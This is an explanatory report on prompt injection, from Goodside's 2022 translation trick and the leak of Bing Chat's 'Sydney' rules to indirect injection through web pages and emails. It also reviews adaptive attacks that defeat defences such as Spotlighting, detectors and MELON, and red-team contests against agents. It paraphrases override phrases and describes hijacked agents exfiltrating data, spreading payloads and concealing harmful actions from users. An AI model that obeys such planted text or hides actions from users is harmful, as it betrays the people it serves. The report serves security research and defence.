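# Adaptive attackers and the changing cost of prompt injection

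## What is prompt injection, and how easy was it at first?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them even though neither the software's operator nor its user authorised them. The attacker sometimes types the text into a chat window. In the more dangerous version, the attacker puts it in a web page, an email or a file that an AI system later opens.

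Prompt injection became public in September 2022, and for a while one typed sentence was often enough to carry it out. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, that prewritten payloads (the texts that attackers plant) had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. The team's own automated attacker, a group of cooperating AI agents, still succeeded.

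### One stream of text

Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each time someone uses an email assistant, for example, the application assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and then any emails the assistant has fetched. The model receives all of this as a single sequence and predicts what comes next.

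Developers put tags around each stretch of text to assign it a role, such as "system" for the operator, "user" for the person asking and "tool" for outside material, and training teaches the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are only more tokens in the same sequence, and no mechanism forces the model to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an ordinary model uses the same embedding whether a word belongs to a command or to a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the embeddings of data, so that commands and data differ from the start.

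Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that four openly available models identified who was speaking by how the text sounded rather than by its role tag. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role tags, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave the models real user messages wrongly tagged as tool output. The classifier still labeled them as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88%, and never put "tool" above 20%.

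The models also followed planted commands more often when they misread them as the user's words. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack worked 2% of the time when this misreading was weakest and 70% of the time when it was strongest. The four models are of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the numbers may not carry over to the largest ones.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

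Suppose the operator of the email assistant has told it to answer only questions about the user's mail. A user then types a message that persuades it to ignore that rule and write a poem about cheese. This is a direct injection, because the attacker types directly to the assistant.

Now suppose a different user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a line asking any assistant that reads it to finish with a poem about cheese. If the summary ends with that poem, this is an indirect injection. The user made an ordinary request and may never have seen the line, and the stranger had no access to the assistant. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden sentence telling the recruiter's screening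 software to approve the candidate.

Jailbreaking is a related problem in which the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's safety training, usually to obtain harmful content. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from prompt injection by whose intentions the attack defeats. A jailbreak works against the model's designer, while a prompt injection works against the user, who may lose private data or files, or find that the assistant has sent emails in their name.

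Indirect prompt injection is easy to distinguish from jailbreaking, but the distinction is less clear for direct injection, where the person typing is also the attacker. Researchers have not agreed on how to separate the two. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a more trusted role, such as the operator's. Kurakin and colleagues reserve the term for instructions that a third party inserts.

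### A sentence in a translation request

Prompt injection was discovered before it had a name. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published the report on 22 September, when the weakness was already publicly known. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with the private report and the data scientist Riley Goodside with the public demonstration.

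Goodside's demonstration, posted on 11 September, needed no programming. He asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, to translate a text from English to French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a taunt as the translation. GPT-3 produced the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He explained that people were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed and sending the result to the model. Web developers had made the same mistake with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a form field. If the program pastes that text into its own command, the database runs it. The fix is a parameterised query,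 in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the user's text separately, so the database can never treat that text as a command.

Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but by April 2023 he had concluded that current models made this extremely difficult, if not impossible. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C therefore recommends that developers treat the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and limit the damage this can cause.

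The first public target appeared within days. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. With only an account and a sentence, Twitter users soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president. A day later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection.

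Academic work followed in November, when Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They studied two attacks, diverting the model from its task ("goal hijacking") and making it reveal its instructions ("prompt leaking"). They achieved both on GPT-3 with simple handwritten inputs and concluded that even "low-aptitude" attackers could do the same.

### Bing Chat gives up its instructions

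In February 2023, the trick that had worked in GPT-3 experiments and on a recruitment bot also worked on a flagship Microsoft product, which made it harder to dismiss. Microsoft had just opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine. TechSpot's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks* (2023) reports that, a day after testers got access, the Stanford student Kevin Liu told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and then got it to reveal them.

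Liu's typed request got the chatbot to reveal its codename, "Sydney", and a list of rules. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* (2023) reported more than 30 rules, on topics from tone of voice to jokes about politicians. Under one rule, which Willison (2023) reproduced that week, the chatbot had to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Microsoft had written this safeguard as text, like the rules it was meant to protect, and Liu's request overrode it.

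Microsoft confirmed that the rules and the codename were genuine, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* (2023). The Decoder had warned at the time that the chatbot might have made them up, since a chatbot can invent plausible rules as readily as it can recite real ones. Liu's attack, made from his own chat window, did little harm beyond embarrassing Microsoft.

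### The attacker leaves the chat window

Two weeks later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), a mostly German group, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They asked what someone other than the user could do to an assistant by planting text where the assistant would read it.

They tested the idea in two main settings. The first was a set of mock applications built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email, looking up an address book and storing notes. The researchers prepared all the content in advance, and nothing touched a real system. The second was the real Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser if the user allowed it. The researchers put instructions in parts of a page that readers don't see, and kept the pages on their own machines so that the public wouldn't come across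 them.

In the mock email application, an incoming message made the assistant send the payload to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another test, the assistant stored part of the payload in its notes, which compromised it again in a later session. Instructions on a web page made Bing Chat try to persuade a user to reveal their real name. The instructions set only the goal, and the model generated the persuasive approach. Bing Chat ended conversations when a user typed a known jailbreak, but accepted such text from a web page.

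These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates for them. Attacks on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot worked much less well inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues also argued that prompt injection takes less technical skill, less money and less knowledge of the model than earlier attacks on machine learning, and that claim holds up. Goodside and Liu had typed a sentence in plain English. GCG, a well-known automated attack from the same year as Greshake and colleagues' paper, sends the target model 512 queries at each of 500 steps, by Nasr and colleagues' account, for a total of 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens.

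### Why agents raised the stakes

The harm an injection can do depends on what the model can do. A hijacked chatbot that only writes text gives a wrong or embarrassing answer, and a person still has to believe it or click on something for it to do further harm. An AI agent acts through tools. If it has a logged-in session, a mailbox and a means of payment, it "executes", as Rijo (2026) puts it in *Explaining prompt injection*. To estimate the risk, David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

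Prompt injection is hard to prevent by design because assistants often have to read and act as part of the same job. An assistant that sorts mail has to open messages from strangers, and it is more useful if it can also reply and delete. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an online PDF with hidden instructions that lead an email assistant to delete its user's messages. They also point out that the separate steps of an attack need not look harmful. Administrators routinely list files, encrypt them and delete the originals, but doing these things in that order for an attacker amounts to ransomware.

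In June 2025, Willison called an especially bad combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak secrets to anyone who gets it to read a paragraph of malicious instructions, and researchers have since shown this in commercial products.

### Counting successes

In 2022, it was obvious without statistics that prompt injection worked. Once models began to resist it, researchers had to measure how often it succeeded, and they do so in different ways.

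The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Kurakin and colleagues compute it over scenarios, each with a user's task, an attacker's goal and a place to plant the payload:

ASR = scenarios in which the attack succeeded ÷ all scenarios tested

Other researchers divide successes by the number of attempts, which can give a very different figure. Suppose an attacker gets ten tries at each of 100 scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 tries succeed, spread over 15 scenarios. The ASR per attempt is 2%, but the share of scenarios broken at least once within ten attempts is 15%. This second figure is called ASR@10, or ASR@k for k attempts, and it matters more to an attacker who can retry freely.

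If each attempt at a single scenario succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, though. Some scenarios resist every attempt, which lowers the overall success rate, while an attacker who learns from failures raises it.

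Studies also define a successful attack differently. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent calls exactly the tool the attacker intended, with details that match almost perfectly, so an agent that obeys the planted text but gets a number wrong counts as having resisted.

### Attackers who adapt, and what they can see

The two main kinds of test differ in whether the attacker learns from failure. A static attack uses a payload written in advance and never changed to suit the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, sees what fails and revises the attack. Computer security has long used adaptive attackers as its standard, but Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models had gone back to static attacks, which made weak defences look strong.

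How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on access, and the same paper distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states, and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. Anyone can have this access to a model whose weights are free to download. At the next level, the attacker can only send queries, but sees the scores the model gives to each possible next token and so can tell how close a failed attempt came to working. At the lowest level, where Goodside, Liu and the Twitter users all worked, the attacker sees only the finished output.

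An indirect attacker may see even less, because someone who plants a sentence in a web page often never learns how a stranger's assistant responded to it. The attacker can instead test the attack on their own account, or on a similar model, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim's assistant.

Computing power and patience matter too. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence can fail at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure in the way cryptography is. That is a sensible standard for judging defences, but it doesn't show what resources a given attacker would need.

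## Why did the first defences look strong, and why did they fail?

Developers tried to stop prompt injection with reminders in the prompt, extra training, filters and hidden checks, and by 2025 they had reported attack success rates close to zero for many of these defences. Most of those rates came from tests with static attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence. When researchers adapted the attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

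### Four families of defence

Suppose an email assistant opens a stranger's message that contains an instruction meant for the assistant. The simplest defence is to add words to the prompt. A developer can warn the model not to obey anything it reads in an email, put special markers around the email (a method called Spotlighting), or repeat the user's request after it (Prompt Sandwiching). These methods assume that the model goes wrong because it loses track of the user's request or can't tell where the email begins and ends. But the model processes the warning as text alongside the email, and may still follow the attacker's text instead.

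StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign changed the model itself, by training it on many examples of planted instructions until it ignored them. The assumption was that the model would also ignore planted instructions it had never seen.

A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads the email before the assistant does and labels it safe or unsafe. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard were all trained on harmless text and known attacks, so they depend on new attacks looking like old ones. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary detector.

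The last family of defences relies on a hidden test. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word along with the suspicious email, and tells it to repeat the word and ignore the email. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the email, so Data Sentinel flags the email. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If both runs make the same tool call, such as a payment to the same account, MELON attributes the call to the email. Both methods assume that the attacker doesn't know about the hidden test or can't write an email that passes it.

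*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that all four families make the same mistake. They check whether the email looks or behaves like a known injection, but not whether the assistant's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change whatever the defence checks. For example, a detector trained on blunt commands may miss a planted instruction worded like a routine office note.

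### Near zero on a fixed test

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) released in 2024. It simulates a bank, a Slack chat workspace, a travel service and an office with email, calendar and files. Each of its 949 security tests pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. The test plants a payload in something the agent will read, then checks whether the agent carried out that goal. Most researchers use the same payload template and change only the goal.

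*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on AgentDojo using OpenAI's GPT-4o. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 58% of tests. Spotlighting lowered that to 42%, repeating the user's request to 28%, and a detector to 8%. The developers of MELON, another defence, had reported about 1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a simple defence of their own, which reduced the attack success rate to zero by having a second model remove anything suspicious from each tool result before the agent saw it.

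They took this result partly as evidence against the benchmark, because a test can't separate good defences from mediocre ones if a generic filter can get a perfect score. They mainly blamed weak attacks, but they also found faults in how other benchmarks are scored. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, even if the tool does something harmless. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether a defended agent can still do its job, so a defence could score well by preventing the agent from doing anything. On AgentDojo, the detector that lowered the attack success rate to 8% also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 83% to 41%.

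A fixed test also goes out of date. Its payloads worked against the models of their day, but developers can train new models and detectors on those payloads or similar ones. A low attack success rate after that may mean only that the defence recognises the test.

### Eight defences, all bypassed

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, published the first study of adaptive attacks on defences for agents. They tested eight defences:

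- three detectors, one of which looked for text too garbled to be natural language
- four changes to the input, namely a warning, markers, a repeated request, and a paraphrase of the outside text meant to scramble any carefully tuned wording
- extra training on failed attacks

The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and faced 100 test cases from InjecAgent.

Zhan and colleagues had white-box access, so they could calculate which extra characters would make the model more likely to call the attacker's tool. When the defence used a detector, they also tuned the characters to evade it. Every defence they tried on either agent then failed in more than 50% of cases. The best-known type of detector, a small classifier trained on injections, had caught 61% of the original attacks. It caught 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

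Part of that success came from the tuned characters themselves, which would have helped against an undefended model too. The original attacks worked 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent, well below the rate the adapted attacks reached against its defences. But adapting the characters to the defence also raised the success rate. Against the paraphrasing defence on Llama, the rate rose from 8% with characters tuned without regard to the defence to 54% with characters tuned to account for the paraphraser.

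An attacker on the open internet rarely has white-box access to a commercial assistant, and the models tested were weak even in 2025. Zhan and colleagues also attacked each defence alone, although a careful developer would combine several. Their study therefore left open whether stronger models would resist attackers with less access.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took up that question in October 2025. Their paper later appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. They had seen a similar pattern in image recognition, where for a decade researchers published defences against doctored pictures and others broke them with variants of known attacks.

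They chose twelve defences from the four families and used four kinds of attacker. The first calculates changes from the model's internal values, as Zhan and colleagues did. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement, which rewards it when an attack comes closer to working. The third is an automated search in which a language model rewrites its own earlier attempts, and the fourth is people. All four repeatedly propose payloads, score the results and revise the most promising candidates. For each defence, the team used the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

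Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95% with the automated search. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%, but it rose to 96%. StruQ failed in every case the team tested. Three of the four detectors let through successful attacks in at least 90% of scenarios, and the fourth, PIGuard, did so in 71%. Data Sentinel failed every time. MELON failed in 76% of scenarios when the search was given no information about it, and in 95% once the attacker knew the design and could write payloads that behaved differently in the second run. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, which mainly target jailbreaks, failed at rates of 96 to 100%.

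The 1% figure makes the prompting defences look stronger than they were, because it came from testing Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, the fixed attack succeeded in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting, barely below the 30% with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues ran the automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. The table gives their results for two commercial models, along with the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini could still complete under each defence.

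| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
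| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini results are the clearest evidence against fixed tests. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so any defence added to it would have scored perfectly. Yet the search broke the model in 75% of scenarios, both without a defence and with PromptGuard. GPT-5 Mini was harder to break than the other models, and the headline rates above 90% don't apply to it. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise its rates too, but they didn't test this.

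PIGuard did relatively well, but it blocked so much harmless text that Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without it. A detector that blocks this much harmless text will also block some attacks by accident.

The study left out an important type of defence, systems that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text so that a payload can't add new steps. Nasr and colleagues excluded these systems because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios, though they note that such systems suit only some tasks.

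### The human contest

For the fourth kind of attacker, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges built from AgentDojo, covering ten models and several defences. Contestants submitted payloads and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They didn't know which model they were attacking or that a defence might be present. Shorter payloads earned more points, and the shortest successful one in each challenge won $200, so contestants had a reason to keep trying after their first success.

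Contestants beat every challenge, producing 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. But the success rate per submission was usually below 15%, and for GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector it rounded to zero.

Although the human contestants beat every challenge, MELON made their work harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, and the rate fell on five of the six models in that comparison. Spotlighting and PromptGuard had no such consistent effect, and on several models submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. A higher rate doesn't prove that the defence did harm, since contestants who had found a working payload could keep submitting shorter versions. One success is enough to call a defence broken, but some broken defences take far more attempts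 to beat than others.

On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the search broke 69% and the humans together broke 100%. The humans had an advantage because a scenario counted as broken if any one of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So in late 2025, an automated attacker was roughly as good as a strong contestant but not as good as a crowd. Later contests and specially trained attackers have changed that comparison.

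### What adaptation adds

Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed payload, tried once, with the best of up to 800 tries. Some of the difference could therefore come from repetition, because an attacker with more tries is more likely to succeed at least once, even without learning from the failures.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the effect of making repeated attempts from the effect of learning from them. It set language models to attack other language models in 21 scenarios, such as a support assistant that must not include a certain code in its replies. The attacker had up to 15 rounds, and the defender had no memory of earlier ones. In one experiment, some attackers saw a record of their previous attempts and the defender's replies, while others had the same 15 tries without the record. The attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without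 it won none.

The experiment covered only three scenarios and two models on each side, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. But repetition without learning achieved little in these scenarios. Zero wins out of 36 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of at most about 10%, well below the 36% of the attackers that could learn.

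Across all 945 contests between Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attackers' success rate rose sharply with the number of rounds. Attackers won only 0.3% of contests in the first round, so a tester who allowed one try would have judged all three models nearly immune. The share of contests won reached 5.1% by round 5, 9.0% by round 10 and 11.4% by round 15, when it was still rising.

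Longer tests can reveal failures that shorter ones miss. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in the operator's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and let an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. These were direct injections, and the team had switched off the model's built-in safety filters. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, none of the five single defences that relied on a model's judgement had let all three secrets through in one reply. All five did so when the test continued, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277, after roughly 2,800 attacks.

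The defences failed with little warning. Replies leaked almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, and then a single round leaked everything. A short test therefore rules out very little. If attacks were independent, 250 failed attacks in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of about 1.2% per attack, and an attacker with 2,500 tries at that rate would almost certainly succeed. Real attackers also learn as they go, so a short test is even less reassuring.

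Most of Deep's team work at Swept AI, and their paper recommends the company's tools, so their conclusion that model-based defences always break deserves some caution. Their data also contain an exception. When they stacked all the defences except a hard-coded filter on the model's replies, 5,000 attacks extracted only fragments of the instructions and no secrets. Nasr and colleagues had found that stacking detectors didn't solve the problem. Both results can be true if layers slow attackers without stopping a strong enough one, but neither study shows how much the layers slow them.

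The gap between fixed and adapted attacks persists on newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI search company Perplexity and Purdue University, tested injections mostly found on real websites against seven models acting as browser agents. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4% of 1,024 tasks. After an automated attacker revised them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79 to 95% against the other five. These higher rates reflect both what the attacker learned and how many attempts it made. They also depend on the attacker's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attacks succeeded in 41% of cases when the goal was a false or altered answer, but in only 8% when it was to change something, such as a file or a message.

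He et al. found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the worst attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. They measured the adaptive attacks on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, which should have made the gap larger. How well a defence withstands adaptive attacks evidently depends on the attacker's strength as well as the defence itself, so neither a static success rate nor a single "adaptive" one is final.

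Each repeated attempt also gives the scoring software another chance to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that sent unchanged harmful requests to a model many times. A check that looked only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while a stricter assessment of the answers gave 50%. The main studies here are less exposed to this problem. Jain and colleagues checked for specific outputs, Chen and colleagues fixed the conditions for success before each test, and Nasr and colleagues reviewed their successful attacks by hand.

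### Were the attackers too well equipped?

The main objection to these studies is that real attackers have less to work with. The automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The human contestants could read the agent's reasoning. Zhan and colleagues had access to the model's internal values. An attacker who plants a sentence in a web page has none of this, and may not have a laboratory's computing budget either.

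Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defences can fail at all, so they assumed an attacker who knows the design and has ample resources. In their view, no experiment can prove a defence robust. The best evidence researchers can get is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

Their data are also direct evidence against part of the objection, because computing power explains little of the result. The search rarely needed its full budget. In the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, and the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200. Attackers didn't need to know about the defence either. MELON failed in 76% of scenarios against an attacker that knew nothing about it, and the contestants succeeded without being told that defences were in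 use.

A better objection is that an attacker may get no feedback. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers who couldn't see the defender's replies won no contests, and someone who plants a payload for strangers to find is in much the same position. Such an attacker can get around this by practising on their own account first. Jain and colleagues tested something close to that when they saved the attacks from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The replayed attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against a different one.

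An attacker who knows which assistant the victim uses, and can open an account on it, can therefore work out most of the attack in private. But the replays reused the same scenario and instructions, while a real victim's assistant will have different emails, tools and settings. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the payload has a much harder task. The studies of 2025 and 2026 show how defences hold up against attackers who can practise on them, but overstate the danger from other attackers.

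Many people who plant injections probably don't practise at all. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to install and can be useful for "blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". How useful they are depends on how many such attacks would otherwise work and how much harmless text the detectors block. In Chen and colleagues' tests with no detector in place, unmodified injections achieved the attacker's goal on at most 4% of tasks. But in a separate test by the same team, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injection on about a fifth of pages where it had also flagged the attack when asked to look for one. The team also asked general-purpose models to act as detectors, and the most accurate one, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. The team's own small detectors, trained on pairs of pages that differed only in the injection, wrongly flagged between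 1 and 7% of harmless pages.

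## How much effort do skilled people need to break current models?

The human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran showed that skilled people could break the models and defences of 2025. Other contests give a better idea of the effort required. In one, 464 people attacked 13 leading models and made about 31 attempts for each success, rising to about 200 for the most resistant model.

### Attacking an email assistant blind

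Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, is a useful earlier comparison because its contestants never saw what the target wrote. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, published in March 2025, reports 621 registered participants and a $10,000 prize pool.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which each contestant wrote an email to the user of a simulated assistant. The user then asked the assistant to summarize recent mail or answer a question about the mailbox. The contestant succeeded if the assistant sent a message that the user had not requested, with specified wording, to a specified address. In the simplest of four set-ups, the assistant read only two emails. In the most complex, it searched the mailbox by topic, so the contestant's email had to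 match the search, and the outgoing message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email.

Microsoft combined each set-up with each of two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and each of five defences, which made 40 levels. The defences were Spotlighting, a text classifier, a second language model acting as judge, TaskTracker (which checks a model's internal activity for signs that an email has changed the model's task), and all four together.

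Contestants knew how the defences worked, and after each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded, such as getting past the defence or triggering the sending tool. They did not see the assistant's reply, its standing instructions or the tool's name. The winner, who competed alone and solved 36 levels, told Microsoft that the contest would have been more realistic if contestants could read the replies, since "an attacker would test on their own accounts first".

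About 3,000 of the 370,724 attempts succeeded, or one in about 120. The defences flagged roughly half of the emails. Of the 180,000 they let through, only 7,200 made the assistant use its sending tool, and 3,000 of those got both the address and the wording right. The flagged emails triggered the tool far more often, in 34,000 of 183,000 cases. Wording that got the assistant to use the tool also tended to get the email flagged.

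Teams that beat a level first failed an average of 89 times against the text classifier, 159 times against TaskTracker and 506 times against the judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the number of failures varied widely between teams, with standard deviations roughly two to five times the averages. On the most complex set-up with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together.

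Microsoft then strengthened the defences, blocked paraphrases of the earlier successes and reopened the contest in March 2025. In 90,916 further attempts, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. This was a success for layered defences, although the attackers still couldn't read the model's replies. Because Microsoft changed so much at once, Abdelnabi and colleagues can't tell which change made the difference.

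### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then. The main evidence on the leading models comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026), which reports on a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest with partners including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

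The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. A contestant saw the conversation between user and agent up to the point where the agent read some outside data. The contestant could write one part of that data, such as a product review or a comment in a code file, and had to use it to make the agent take a harmful action chosen by the organisers. In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the contestant had to make the assistant post a one-star review instead.

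The attack also had to stay hidden from the user, so the shopping assistant had to say that the five-star review was up. Most people read an agent's final answer but not its long record of tool calls, so they may miss an attack that the answer doesn't mention. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on how well it hid the attack, with a threshold of 7. Seven scenarios used only the first check.

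Contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and they broke every model at least once. The success rate per attempt was 3.2% overall, 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Dividing one by the success rate gives the average number of attempts per success:

- all models together: about 31
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 12
- Claude Haiku 4.5: about 77
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: about 100
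- Claude Opus 4.5: about 200

An earlier Gray Swan contest on AI agents, in spring 2025, produced almost the same average. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or one success in every 29 attempts. The rules and models differed, so the averages can't show whether attacks became harder between the contests.

Around 60 of 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, or about one in 200, but making 200 attempts won't necessarily get an attacker in. All the successes fell within 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the organisers left out four from a pilot round). Nobody succeeded in the other 24, whereas attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A payload that has worked once is still worth keeping. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful payloads on the Claude and GPT models those payloads had broken, at least half worked again.

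The quality of the attempts also matters, and the contest rate averages over everything people typed, including first guesses. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 would be more than 99%, so here, too, some targets are evidently much harder to break than others.

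Requiring attacks to stay hidden from the user lowered their success rate. Contestants got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the test on the final reply. For Opus 4.5, the figures imply that the agent took the action in about 2% of attempts and didn't reveal it in a quarter of those. An attacker who didn't care whether the user noticed would therefore have needed about 50 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 instead of 200.

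Contestants kept succeeding against each model at a nearly steady rate as attempts accumulated. If they had been using up a small number of weaknesses, the rate should have fallen. But they could also adapt a payload that had worked in one scenario to the next, so the steady rate doesn't necessarily mean they kept finding new ideas.

### A few people, and fewer ideas

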